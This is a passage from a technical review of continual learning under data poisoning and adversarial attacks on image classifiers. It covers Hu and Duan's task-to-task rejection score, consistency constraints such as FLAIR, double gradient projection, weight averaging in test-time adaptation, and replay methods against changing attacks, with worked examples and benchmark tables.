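Here u is the change that a task makes to the weights. The matrices D¹ and D² are calculated from the penalties and from how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. They cancel the effect of the weights from before the two updates, so damage from earlier tasks does not affect the score. The cancellation is exact for linear models with a squared loss and approximate for other models.

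In the single-weight example, D¹ is 2 and D² is 1. At the fourth task, the last update was −3 and the one before it was +2, so the score is |2 × (−3) − 2| = 8. This is the difference between the values that the third and fourth tasks suggest. For tasks 2 to 5, the scores are 8, 0, 8 and 0.

A high score shows that two consecutive tasks point in different directions, but not which one is poisoned. Hu and Duan's algorithm therefore discards both updates by restoring the model to its state before the pair. If an attacker poisons ten well-separated tasks out of 100, the algorithm could discard 20 tasks, half of them clean.

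A run of poisoned tasks could still cause trouble. As Hu and Duan write the algorithm, the first task after a rollback gets no score, because the system has discarded one of the models needed to calculate it. In the example, suppose the attacker poisons tasks 2, 3 and 4:

- Task 2 triggers a rollback, which returns the weight to 0.
- Task 3 gets no score, so the learner accepts it and the weight moves to 4.
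- Task 4 matches task 3, so its score is 0 and the learner accepts it too.
- Task 5 is clean but differs from task 4, so the algorithm discards both and returns to the weight after task 3.

The weight is back at 4, and the poison from task 3 is still in the model. If only two tasks in a row had been poisoned, the second rollback would have removed all the poison.

If the algorithm keeps the full matrices, it stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights. A linear classifier with 768 features and 100 classes has 76,800 weights, so it would need nearly 18 billion numbers. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix reduces this to a few numbers per weight but makes the score less accurate.

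### Setting a threshold that comes with a guarantee

For linear models, Hu and Duan derive a threshold that limits false rejections over the whole sequence of tasks. In the single-weight example, suppose each clean task's value is 0 plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Without an attack, the score is the difference between two noise terms, and its square averages 2σ².

Markov's inequality states that a quantity that can't be negative exceeds k times its average with a probability of at most 1/k. If there are T tasks and k is T/ε, the chance of a false rejection is at most ε/T for each task, and so at most ε for the whole sequence. This gives a threshold of

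$$\theta=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\epsilon}}$$

With 100 tasks and ε at 5%, the threshold is about 63σ, which is very loose. If the noise is normally distributed, a threshold of about 4.9σ would give the same protection against false rejections. Markov's inequality requires a much larger value because it holds for every kind of noise. Hu and Duan also give a tighter threshold for noise in which extreme values are rare.

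Even the loose threshold can work in the long run, because the learner increases its penalty over time and ends up weighting all tasks roughly equally. With 100 tasks, a poisoned value of 63σ that passes the test moves the final average by about 0.63σ, compared with a typical error of 0.1σ from clean noise alone. With 10,000 tasks, the threshold rises to 632σ, but the effect on the average falls to about 0.063σ, compared with a typical error of 0.01σ from clean noise.

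Hu and Duan prove that if the attacker poisons K tasks, the model's expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as K²/(εT). The proof assumes a linear model, the same correct weights for every task, an attacker who changes only the labels, and tasks that keep supplying information about every feature. It bounds each attack separately, by its effect on the next score, so it isn't clear that it covers neighbouring attacks that cancel each other out, as those on tasks 3 and 4 do in the example above.

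### Testing the score on images

Hu and Duan tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They shuffled each dataset's 50,000 training images, divided them into 100 tasks of 500, and poisoned ten tasks chosen at random. For CIFAR-100, they extracted features with a large pre-trained network and trained only a linear classifier on them. The attacker added 10 to every feature of every image in a poisoned task. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch and used the diagonal approximation.

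These tests used a simpler threshold, which flagged a task if its score was more than 2.5 times the average score of the previous five tasks. It caught all ten attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the learner's accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner, while EWC and iCaRL learned more slowly under the same attack. The attacks were hard to see in the CIFAR-100 accuracy because it stayed fairly stable, but they caused clear peaks in the score.

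The tests favoured rejection in several ways. Each task was a random sample of the whole dataset, so discarding one removed about 1% of the data and no entire class. Clean tasks also closely resembled one another, which made a poisoned one stand out. In class-incremental learning, clean tasks contain different classes and could also produce high scores. The attack on CIFAR-100 was conspicuous enough for an operator to find by comparing the average features of each task. With ten poisoned tasks placed at random among 100, the chance of three in a row was also only about 7%.

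The experiments also differed from the algorithm in discarding only the latest update after flagging a task, instead of the last two. This avoids losing clean data when the latest task is the poisoned one. But if the test misses an attack and then flags the clean task that follows, the learner loses the clean update and keeps the poisoned one.

An attacker might also be able to manipulate the simpler threshold. If normal scores are about 1, the threshold is 2.5. A single attack with a score of 20 would raise the average of the last five scores to 4.8 and the threshold to 12. For the next few tasks, attacks with scores of up to 12 would pass. The operator can prevent this by leaving flagged scores out of the average.

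### When rejection can't work

The guarantee for rejection holds only if the attacker poisons a few tasks in a long sequence. Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, size and direction. An attack is frequent if the attacker poisons a constant share of tasks, and infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed however long the sequence gets. It is unbounded if the allowed size of each change to the data, measured by its average square, grows at least as fast as the number of tasks. It is shifted if the changes push the data in a consistent direction on average, rather than averaging out to zero.

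| Frequency | Size | Shifted? | What they prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee that the model converges |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee that the model converges |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Converges if the learner uses task-to-task rejection |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Converges faster with a specially chosen penalty |

Hu and Duan prove the negative results for learners that use the penalty described above, in the simple case where all clean tasks come from the same distribution. Since these learners aren't guaranteed to converge even in that case, they aren't guaranteed to converge in more general settings.

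The proof for shifted attacks again uses a single weight. Let its correct value be w\*, and suppose the attacker adds the same amount Δ to the data in every task. Whatever penalty the learner chooses, each update is a weighted average of the old weight and the new value. If c is the share given to the old weight, the average error m after task t follows

$$m_t-\Delta=c_t\,(m_{t-1}-\Delta)$$

The learner can learn the correct value from clean data only if the influence of its starting weight fades to zero, which requires the product of all the values of c to approach zero. But then, by the equation, its average error under attack approaches Δ. If the learner resists change enough to avoid this, it keeps part of its initial error even without an attack.

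The poisoned data look exactly like clean data from a world in which the correct value is w\* + Δ, so no method that relies on these data alone could distinguish the two cases, with or without a penalty. An operator would need trusted information, such as examples collected before the attack began.

However, the attacker in this proof poisons every task. Hu and Duan's definition of frequent poisoning would also cover an attacker who poisons 5% of tasks, but the proof doesn't show that 5% is enough. If the other 95% are consistent with one another, a learner may be able to recognise a large shift in the poisoned 5%.

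Noise that averages out to zero is less harmful, because the learner can reduce it by averaging over many tasks. Averaging over T tasks divides the noise's variance by at most T, so some error always remains if the attacker can increase the variance in proportion to T.

If the noise is bounded but affects nearly every task, rejection would discard almost all the data, whereas averaging works. For this case, Hu and Duan choose the penalty to limit the damage. An attacker with a fixed noise budget does the most harm by putting all the noise into the direction where the model is most sensitive. Their method increases the penalty in the most sensitive directions until the model is equally sensitive in each, so the attacker gains nothing by picking one over another. The benefit depends on where the remaining error lies. If nearly all of it is in the direction with the least data, the method's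 proven limit on the error is no better than that of an EWC-style penalty.

In a simulation with eight features and ten tasks, the method reduced error faster than the EWC-style penalty. It also did better than EWC and iCaRL on CIFAR-100 when the attacker added carefully chosen noise to every task. iCaRL did much worse than EWC in that test, although it had done better when the attacker shifted only ten tasks. Hu and Duan suggest that iCaRL's stored clean examples helped it resist the occasional shifts, but that its lack of a penalty made it more sensitive to noise in every task.

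## Keeping outputs consistent as new classes are added

A consistency constraint penalises changes in the model's behaviour during training that the new task does not require. The model can still learn from the task, whereas rejecting the update would discard everything the task contained.

Researchers use "consistency" for two different constraints. Old–new consistency requires the model to give the same outputs on an input before and after an update, which protects against forgetting. Perturbation consistency requires one version of the model to give the same outputs on an input and on a slightly altered copy, which protects against evasion.

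### The two losses

Both constraints usually rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of class probabilities. It is zero when the two sets match. The standard loss for old–new consistency is distillation:

$$L_{\text{old–new}}(x)=\tau^{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{f_{t-1}(x)}{\tau}\right)\Big\|\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{f_{t}(x)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

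Here fₜ₋₁ gives the logits before the update, fₜ gives them afterwards, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The comparison covers only the old classes, because the old model has no outputs for the new ones.

The temperature τ controls how much the unlikely classes count. If the old model gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 2. The higher temperature makes the new model copy more of what the old model learned about the wrong answers, such as which is most plausible. The factor τ² keeps the penalty from shrinking as the temperature rises.

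The loss for perturbation consistency uses only the current model:

$$L_{\text{pert}}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}(f_t(x_{\text{adv}}))\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(f_t(x))\right)$$

The altered copy, x_adv, comes from an attack such as PGD within the permitted limit. TRADES adds this term to the ordinary classification loss. The term does not involve an earlier model, so it does nothing to prevent forgetting.

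### Why matching the old outputs is not enough

Two models can give the same output on an input and still differ in how easily an attacker can change their answers. Suppose the input is a single number, and at x = 1 the correct class leads by a logit margin of 1. If the old model's margin falls by 0.5 for each unit the input moves, its decision boundary is 2 units away. If the updated model has the same margin at x = 1 but it falls by 5 per unit, the boundary is only 0.2 units away. The distillation loss at x = 1 is zero, but an attacker has to move the input only a tenth as far to change the updated model's answer.

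Training on many inputs limits the slope in the directions in which ordinary images differ. An attacker can use any of the thousands of other directions.

*Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) compares methods that differ only in this respect. The results below come from SVHN, split into five tasks of two digits each, with no stored images. All three methods train on attacked images of the new classes. TRADES adds perturbation consistency, a variant of LwF adds distillation on clean images, and FLAIR, the paper's own method, also preserves the old model's behaviour on attacked images.

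| Accuracy on SVHN after five tasks (%) | Clean images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 19.1 | 6.8 |
| LwF variant | 58.0 | 3.2 |
| FLAIR | 65.2 | 16.0 |

TRADES forgot almost everything except the last two digits. The LwF variant retained far more but was robust on hardly any of it. The contrast was weaker on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the LwF variant scored 14.8% under AutoAttack and FLAIR scored 17.0%.

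### Preserving the response to an attack

The first of FLAIR's two changes to distillation removes a conflict between learning new classes and remembering old ones. An attack on an image of a new class often works by raising the logit of an old class. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, pushes down the logit of each wrong class in proportion to the probability the model assigns to that class. If the attack raises an old class's probability from 5% to 60%, the push becomes twelve times as strong. Meanwhile, distillation pulls the same logit toward the old model's value.

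FLAIR therefore separates the logits, applying the new task's loss only to the outputs for new classes and distillation only to the outputs for old ones. It also distils on attacked images instead of clean ones and uses no temperature.

The other change, flatness-preserving distillation, compares how the two versions of the model respond to the same perturbation:

$$L_{\text{flat}}=D\left(\Delta f_t,\;\Delta f_{t-1}\right),\qquad \Delta f=f(x_{\text{adv}})-f(x)$$

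D is a measure of difference such as the KL divergence. For a small perturbation δ, the change in output depends mainly on the slope and curvature of the model around the input:

$$\Delta f\approx\nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H(x)\,\delta$$

The gradient ∇f is the slope, and the matrix H describes the curvature. Calculating H directly takes a lot of computation, whereas Δf takes one extra pass through each model. In the example with a single number, moving the input by 0.1 changes the old model's margin by 0.05 and the new model's by 0.5. This loss detects that difference between the models, while distillation at x = 1 does not.

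The loss keeps the response similar to what it was before, but not necessarily small, so it preserves any fragility the old model had around particular inputs. It also acts only on the images available during the update, so without a memory it can protect the old classes only indirectly.

Cho and colleagues tested FLAIR in the class-incremental setting, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 in both training and attacks. FLAIR+ is the same method with stronger data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. For each dataset, the "best other method" in the table is the most robust of the 10 alternatives without a memory or the 13 with one.

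| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored images: best other method | 16.3 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| No stored images: FLAIR | 17.0 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| No stored images: FLAIR+ | 20.5 | 10.2 | 27.2 |
| 2,000 stored images: best other method | 27.1 | 8.7 | 26.7 |
| 2,000 stored images: FLAIR | 27.7 | 13.5 | 29.8 |
| 2,000 stored images: FLAIR+ | 30.1 | 14.4 | 40.1 |

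FLAIR came first every time, but its lead on CIFAR-10 was less than a percentage point, and the tables don't show how much results varied between runs. Without stored images, FLAIR's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.0%, barely above the 16.3% of networks that had forgotten all but the last two classes. Those networks were robust on most images of the two classes they remembered, while FLAIR was robust on a similar total number of images spread over more classes. FLAIR's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was much higher, at 43.6% compared with about 19%.

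FLAIR also appears to forget much less robustness. On CIFAR-10 without a memory, accuracy under PGD on earlier tasks fell by an average of 22.1 points between learning them and the end of training, compared with 72.4 points for plain adversarial training. But FLAIR also had less accuracy to lose. With five tasks of equal size, the average robust accuracy just after learning each task equals the final average plus four fifths of the average loss above, which gives about 36% for FLAIR and 74% for plain adversarial training. The second figure is inflated because a network that has forgotten the old classes only has to choose between the two new ones, but FLAIR's lower starting point still explains part of its advantage in forgetting.

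Cho and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time on CIFAR-10, again without stored images.

| Parts in use | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Robust accuracy lost on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated logits, no distillation | 22.6 | 9.2 | 53.3 |
| With distillation on attacked images | 40.2 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| With flatness preservation (FLAIR) | 43.6 | 17.0 | 22.1 |
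| With augmentation (FLAIR+) | 44.2 | 20.5 | 24.7 |

Distillation contributed the most. Flatness preservation added 1.2 points under AutoAttack and augmentation added 3.4, but the network scored 16.4% with augmentation and neither kind of distillation. In the main comparison, only FLAIR+ uses the stronger augmentation, so FLAIR is the fairer version to compare with other methods.

In separate measurements on test images from earlier tasks, the flatness term cut the average change in the model's slope by 40% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on CIFAR-100, which supports the idea behind it. Cho and colleagues did not separately test the hypothesis that this change in slope causes the loss of robustness. Their attacks target the final model directly, and Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, found FLAIR still vulnerable to attacks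 prepared on its earlier versions.

### Blocking the weight changes that would do harm

FLAIR penalises changes in behaviour, but training can still produce some of them if they improve performance on the new task enough. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, try to prevent such changes by restricting the directions in which the weights can move. Their method, double gradient projection, stores no old images.

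It extends gradient projection memory (GPM), an older method that protects only accuracy. Suppose a layer receives three numbers, and the second and third are zero for every old image, as in (2, 0, 0). An update can change the weights on those two numbers by any amount without affecting the layer's output for old images. GPM finds the directions in the layer's input space that old images don't use and confines each update to them.

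An attacker can exploit the same freedom. If the new task has raised the weight on the second number from 0 to 30, a small change to an old image that turns (2, 0, 0) into (2, 0.1, 0) shifts the output by 3. Unaltered old images still give the old outputs, but the network is now sensitive to a change that previously had no effect.

Double gradient projection blocks this second axis as well:

1. After each task, it records each layer's inputs for a sample of the task's images and finds the main directions in which they lie.
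2. It works out how those layer inputs would move if the images changed slightly, and finds the main directions of that movement.
3. It adds both sets of directions to a pool.
4. During later tasks, it removes from every update the part that lies along any direction in the pool.

If G is the gradient that would update a layer's weights and the columns of P are the blocked directions, step 4 is

$$G\leftarrow G-PP^{\top}G$$

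The method preserves the robustness a network gets from another defence, but does not make the network robust by itself. The other defence must flatten the network's response to small changes in its input. In the main tests, that defence was input gradient regularisation, which penalises the slope of the loss with respect to the image.

Tracking every pixel separately would make step 2 slow, so Ru and colleagues add the slopes for all pixels together and preserve the sum. This weakens the guarantee considerably. For example, if an output's slopes for two pixels grow from +1 and −1 to +10 and −10, the sum stays at zero, but an attacker who can shift each pixel by ε can now move the output by 20ε instead of 2ε. However, in the experiments, the slopes for images from the first task stayed fairly similar over later tasks, so the shortcut may matter less in practice than in principle.

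The table shows average accuracy under AutoAttack after ten tasks, over five runs. GEM is a replay method that uses stored examples to adjust the direction of each update.

| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy for forgetting | 14.1 | 14.1 | 10.3 |
| GEM | 12.1 | 11.9 | 21.2 |
| EWC | 39.4 | 45.1 | 12.6 |
| GPM | 70.4 | 68.8 | 34.4 |
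| Double gradient projection | 81.6 | 81.6 | 36.6 |

GPM blocks only the directions from step 1, so the comparison with it shows the effect of blocking the second set. Blocking that set added 11 to 13 points on the MNIST tasks but about 2 on CIFAR-100, where it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 53.7% to 48.0%. Ru and colleagues suggest that the extra blocked directions leave the network less room to learn. The pool can also fill up after many tasks, and the method then has to discard the least important directions.

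Testing with a weaker attack can be very misleading. On Permuted MNIST, GEM scored 75.5% under PGD, apparently with pixel changes of up to 40/255, but 12.1% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 20/255. The FGSM results on CIFAR-100 look like a mistake, since all eight methods compared were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

These tests were easier than FLAIR's. AutoAttack's perturbation limit on CIFAR-100 was 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Ru and colleagues explain that at the usual limits every method, including theirs, lost much of its robustness on a task after learning two or three more. Each task also had its own first layer, and on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet its own classifier, so the network had to be told which task an image came from. The results therefore provide little evidence about class-incremental learning.

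Ru and colleagues also argue that ordinary remedies for forgetting clash with robust training, but their evidence is mixed. On clean Permuted MNIST, Synaptic Intelligence, a weight penalty, did no better than using no remedy (both about 37%), but EWC reached 84.9%.

### Resisting small changes to the weights

A model can also forget because its own weights shift slightly. Zhou, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Perturbing to Preserve*, studied learners that see each example in a stream only once, apart from a small replay memory. Some examples that the model classified correctly were wrong again within 50 or 100 training steps, even when the weights had hardly moved. For an example with margin γ, they estimate the smallest change to the weights θ that would flip the answer:

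$$r=\frac{|\gamma|}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\gamma\rVert}$$

This radius is like the distance from an input to the decision boundary, except that the weights move and the input stays fixed. A margin of 0.4 divided by a slope of 8 gives a radius of 0.05.

Their method, PDFK, tries to enlarge this radius and to make the weights less jumpy. For each batch of correctly classified replay examples, it looks for a small change to the weights that alters the model's outputs as much as possible. It starts from random noise, because the slope of the KL divergence is zero when the weights have not changed, and then takes one step in the most damaging direction. Training penalises the difference between the outputs before and after this change. PDFK also keeps a running average of the weights:

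$$\bar\theta_t=a\,\theta_t+(1-a)\,\bar\theta_{t-1}$$

When a is small, the averaged model changes slowly. An additional penalty keeps the current model's outputs on replayed examples close to the averaged model's. This is a form of old–new consistency in which the teacher changes gradually, so the learner doesn't need to know when one task ends and another begins.

On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 stored examples, replay alone reached 25.1% accuracy. Adding the averaged model raised this to 37.5%, adding the weight perturbations instead raised it to 35.5%, and adding both raised it to 39.9%. Accuracy also depended on the type of perturbation. Random noise applied to all replay examples gave 37.4%, perturbing the weights in the most damaging direction gave 38.7%, and limiting that perturbation to correctly classified examples gave 39.9%.

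Much of PDFK's gain comes from averaging, which an earlier method, MKD, already used. Across twelve combinations of dataset and memory size with clear task boundaries, PDFK scored between 0.5 points lower and 3.6 points higher than MKD.

Zhou and colleagues did not test any attacks or report robust accuracy. When they added random noise to the weights after training, PDFK's accuracy initially fell less than half as fast as MKD's. This is some reason to expect PDFK to resist a poisoned update that moves the weights only slightly, although a poisoner, unlike random noise, can choose the direction of the movement and repeat it. A model that tolerates changes to its weights may also still be vulnerable to changes in its inputs.

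### Weight averaging under poisoning

Better evidence on averaging comes from test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps updating on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, so anyone who can send it an input can try to poison it. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated this danger by assuming too strong an attacker. The attacker they consider knows the model's initial weights but not its current ones, cannot see other users' inputs, and has to act while the model is adapting. This attacker queries the model, trains a substitute on its answers, and uses the substitute to design the poisoned inputs.

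The tests used images with heavy corruptions such as noise and blur, which adaptation is meant to handle. CoTTA and ROID both average their weights over time. TENT updates the model to make its predictions more confident, and SAR is a more cautious method of the same kind. The table shows the share of other users' images that each model misclassified when the poison was spread evenly through the stream.

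| Error on legitimate images (%) | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |

Without any adaptation, the error was 43.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 82.1% on ImageNet-C. The attack therefore left TENT with a higher error on CIFAR-10-C than the unadapted model, while CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all the benefit of adapting. Both methods were less secure on ImageNet-C. When the poison arrived in a burst instead of evenly, the worst attack raised CoTTA's error from 62.5% to 72.4%.

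CoTTA and ROID differ from the other methods in more ways than averaging, so Su and colleagues also added defences one at a time to a simple method that, like TENT, rewards confident predictions. One of their two attacks pushes the model towards confident mistakes, and the other pushes it towards uncertainty.

| Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Confident-mistake attack | Uncertainty attack |
|---|---|---|
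| No defence | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Ignoring uncertain inputs | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Also matching outputs on augmented copies | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Also averaging the weights | 20.2 | 19.8 |

Averaging cut the error by 3.8 points under one attack and 0.3 under the other. It came last, when little damage remained to prevent, so the experiment doesn't show what averaging would achieve alone. Matching the model's outputs on an input and its augmented copies gave the largest improvement against confident mistakes. This is perturbation consistency with ordinary image changes instead of an attack.

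Averaging works by slowing changes to the model's weights. Su and colleagues kept 99.9% of the old average at each update. If an attack moved the current weights to a bad position and held them there, the average would move about 10% of the way there in 100 updates and half of the way in about 700. A short attack would therefore do limited harm, but a sustained one could still succeed, and the model would recover just as slowly. Neither of the two new attacks was designed to account for averaging.

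### When consistency protects the poison

Old–new consistency relies on the previous model being sound. If an attacker has already poisoned that model, the constraint helps preserve the damage.

In the blurring experiment by Pawlak and colleagues, a stronger LwF penalty protected later tasks but harmed performance on earlier ones. The table shows how many points of accuracy each task lost to the attack.

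| Penalty strength | Loss on earlier tasks | Loss on later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

The results at strength 10 match the main CIFAR-100 test, which had three tasks before the poisoned one and two after it. In that setup, the average loss over the five clean tasks was 6.9 points at strength 1 and 7.2 at strength 10, so the stronger penalty did not reduce the overall damage.

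Pawlak and colleagues attribute the result to plasticity, because a model that changes less is harder to poison and one that never changes can't be poisoned at all. This explains the smaller loss on later tasks but not the larger loss on earlier ones. The larger loss may come from LwF's reliance on the blurred images, mentioned earlier. It could also arise because the damaged model becomes the teacher for the next update, and a strong penalty then makes the learner reproduce that model's mistakes. Or a stronger penalty may leave the model with more accuracy to lose on earlier tasks. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

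The earlier example of a single weight shows how a penalty can both reduce the effect of poisoned data and make that effect last longer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 makes each update move the weight a tenth of the way to the value that best fits the data, instead of halfway. The table tracks learners with each penalty after a single poisoned task.

| Error in the weight | After the poisoned task | After 3 clean tasks | After 10 clean tasks |
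|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Penalty of 9 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The stronger penalty lets in a fifth as much poison, but by the third clean task more of it remains.

Perturbation consistency can amplify the harm from a wrong label, even though it has no earlier model to copy. If an attacker labels a picture of a cat as a dog and the model learns that label, the constraint trains the model to classify every small variation of the picture as a dog too. PDFK has a similar weakness. It protects replay examples that the model classifies correctly according to their stored labels, so a mislabelled example that the model has learned would get the same protection as a correctly labelled one.

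Double gradient projection could make poisoning permanent. After each task, it adds that task's directions to the pool, and later updates can't change the weights along them. If the task was poisoned, no amount of later clean data can undo the damage in those directions. Ru and colleagues tested only evasion attacks, as did Cho and colleagues, so there is no measurement of how often this would happen. An operator who restores a checkpoint after a suspicious task would also have to delete the directions the task added to the pool.

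## Staying consistent while adapting to new kinds of attack

In another line of research, the classes stay fixed and the attacks change. The learner trains to resist one attack, then another, and may forget how to resist the first. *Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) compares this to domain-incremental learning.

Plain adversarial training can make a network forget its defence against an earlier attack. On MNIST, a network trained against PGD and then FGSM scored 97.0% under FGSM but 2.6% under PGD. In the opposite order, it scored 96.5% under FGSM and 94.7% under PGD. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) also found that fine-tuning a model on individual attacks reduced the sum of its robust accuracies.

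### What counts as a new attack

FGSM and PGD search the same set of permitted changes in different ways. A network that resisted every change within the limit would resist both attacks, regardless of which came first. The MNIST network that scored 97.0% under FGSM had learned to withstand one large step but not many small ones, so its FGSM score was a poor measure of its robustness.

A new attack can also come with a new limit on how it may change the image. StAdv shifts the positions of pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, and Recolor alters an image's colours. A network can resist every small change in brightness and still fail against these attacks. Learning to resist them extends the network's protection, whereas training against a new search method closes a gap in protection it should already have had.

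### Penalising how far an attack moves the logits

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks with different limits. The defender trains a network against the attacks known at the start, releases it, and fine-tunes it briefly whenever researchers discover a new attack.

Their method relies on a bound on the gap between a network's losses under two attacks. Let h(x) be the logits for input x, and let C₁(x) and C₂(x) be the altered inputs that each attack allows. If L₁ is the larger of the two average losses, then with high probability

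$$L_1-L_2\le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\right)+D$$

M limits how fast the loss can change as the logits change, and D accounts for the error from estimating the averages from only n examples. D shrinks as n grows.

The proof compares two attacked copies of the same image. Their losses differ by at most M times the distance between their logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum in the brackets, which adds the distances from each copy's logits to those of the original image. For cross-entropy, M is about 1.4. If one attack moves the logits by at most 1 and the other by at most 3, the losses differ by at most 5.7, ignoring D. If training reduces the larger shift from 3 to 1, the limit falls to 2.8.

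The bound is a limited guide to forgetting. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, it compares two attacks on one network, whereas forgetting is a difference between a network before and after an update. The bound also requires a loss that changes gradually, so it does not directly cover accuracy, which changes abruptly at the decision boundary. The classification loss is still needed, because a network that gave every input the same logits would satisfy the bound perfectly but be useless.

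The penalty that follows from the bound is the average distance an attack can move the logits:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

This is a form of perturbation consistency. It is close to TRADES but uses the Euclidean distance between logits instead of the KL divergence. Dai and colleagues add it to the initial training, before any new attack has appeared, and to each round of fine-tuning, where it applies to the attack used in the current batch. To save time, they search for the worst-case perturbation in a single step.

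In the main test on CIFAR-10, the network faced an L2 attack, StAdv, an L∞ attack and Recolor, in that order. Union accuracy is the share of images on which the network withstands all four attacks. The training hours cover the initial training and the three updates.

| Attacks used in fine-tuning | Clean (%) | StAdv (%) | Union (%) | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 90.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
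| Newest only, with penalty | 90.5 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| One known attack per batch | 86.6 | 44.8 | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6 | 58.5 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
| Worst known attack for each image | 83.6 | 57.5 | 36.0 | 26.8 |

The methods in the third and fourth rows choose attacks at random, favouring those that currently cause the most errors. Returning to old attacks this way raised union accuracy from 2.5% to 29.4%, and the penalty raised it by another 5.5 points. When training did not return to old attacks, the penalty slowed forgetting but did not stop it. Accuracy under StAdv fell from 61.5% just after training on that attack to 25.8% two updates later.

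The penalty may help mainly by giving the network a better starting point. After training only on the L2 attack, the network scored 2.1% under StAdv if trained without the penalty and 48.2% if trained with it.

That initial training took 17.2 hours instead of 8.7, although another table in the paper gives 11.2 hours for what appears to be the same run. Over the whole sequence, training on the worst attack for each image took about as long as the regularised method and gave slightly higher union accuracy. But its accuracy on clean images was four points lower, and its last update took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for the regularised method. The penalty is therefore most useful to a defender who has time for a long initial training run but needs quick updates.

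The gains were much smaller on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, and the penalty usually brought no improvement on CIFAR-100. Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the worst-case change in the penalty with random noise, which takes less computation. The noise helped in initial training but often reduced union accuracy in fine-tuning.

### Replaying old attacks without storing them

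Returning to an old attack is easy for a defender who still has the training images and the attack's code. Zhou and Hua assume that privacy rules or other restrictions have put the old data out of reach. Their method, AIR (anisotropic and isotropic replay), keeps only the previous version of the network and makes substitutes from the new attack's images:

1. It adds random noise to each attacked image and rotates, crops, flips or partly erases it. This disrupts the attack's pattern but leaves the object recognisable.
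2. It blends random pairs of attacked images, giving each between 30% and 70% of the weight.
3. It distils the old network's outputs on both kinds of substitute into the new network.
4. It trains the new network to give matching outputs on an attacked image and its altered copy from step 1.

The total loss adds these terms to ordinary adversarial training on the new attack:

$$L=L_{\text{AT}}+\lambda_{1}\,(L_{\text{altered}}+L_{\text{blended}})+\lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{match}}$$

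Step 3 (old–new consistency) trains the new network to match the old one's output on the altered copy. Step 4 (perturbation consistency) trains it to give the same output on the attacked image as on that copy. Together, the steps link the new network's output on the attacked image to the old network's output on the copy. Distilling on the attacked images themselves could cause a conflict, because the old network's outputs on a new attack may contradict the correct labels.

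Zhou and Hua first tried averaging the old network's outputs on the two original images for each blended image. Training sometimes collapsed, apparently because the errors in both outputs accumulated, so they used the old network's output on the blended image instead.

AIR was compared with joint training, which uses all the attacks at once and normally serves as an upper limit on performance. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 network trained first against PGD, then against FGSM, and then on unaltered images.

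| Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | PGD | FGSM | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 21.9 | 36.8 | 84.6 |
| EWC | 27.3 | 51.7 | 75.2 |
| Frozen features | 44.4 | 53.6 | 73.8 |
| AIR | 42.4 | 52.4 | 76.7 |
| Joint training | 44.4 | 51.4 | 70.6 |

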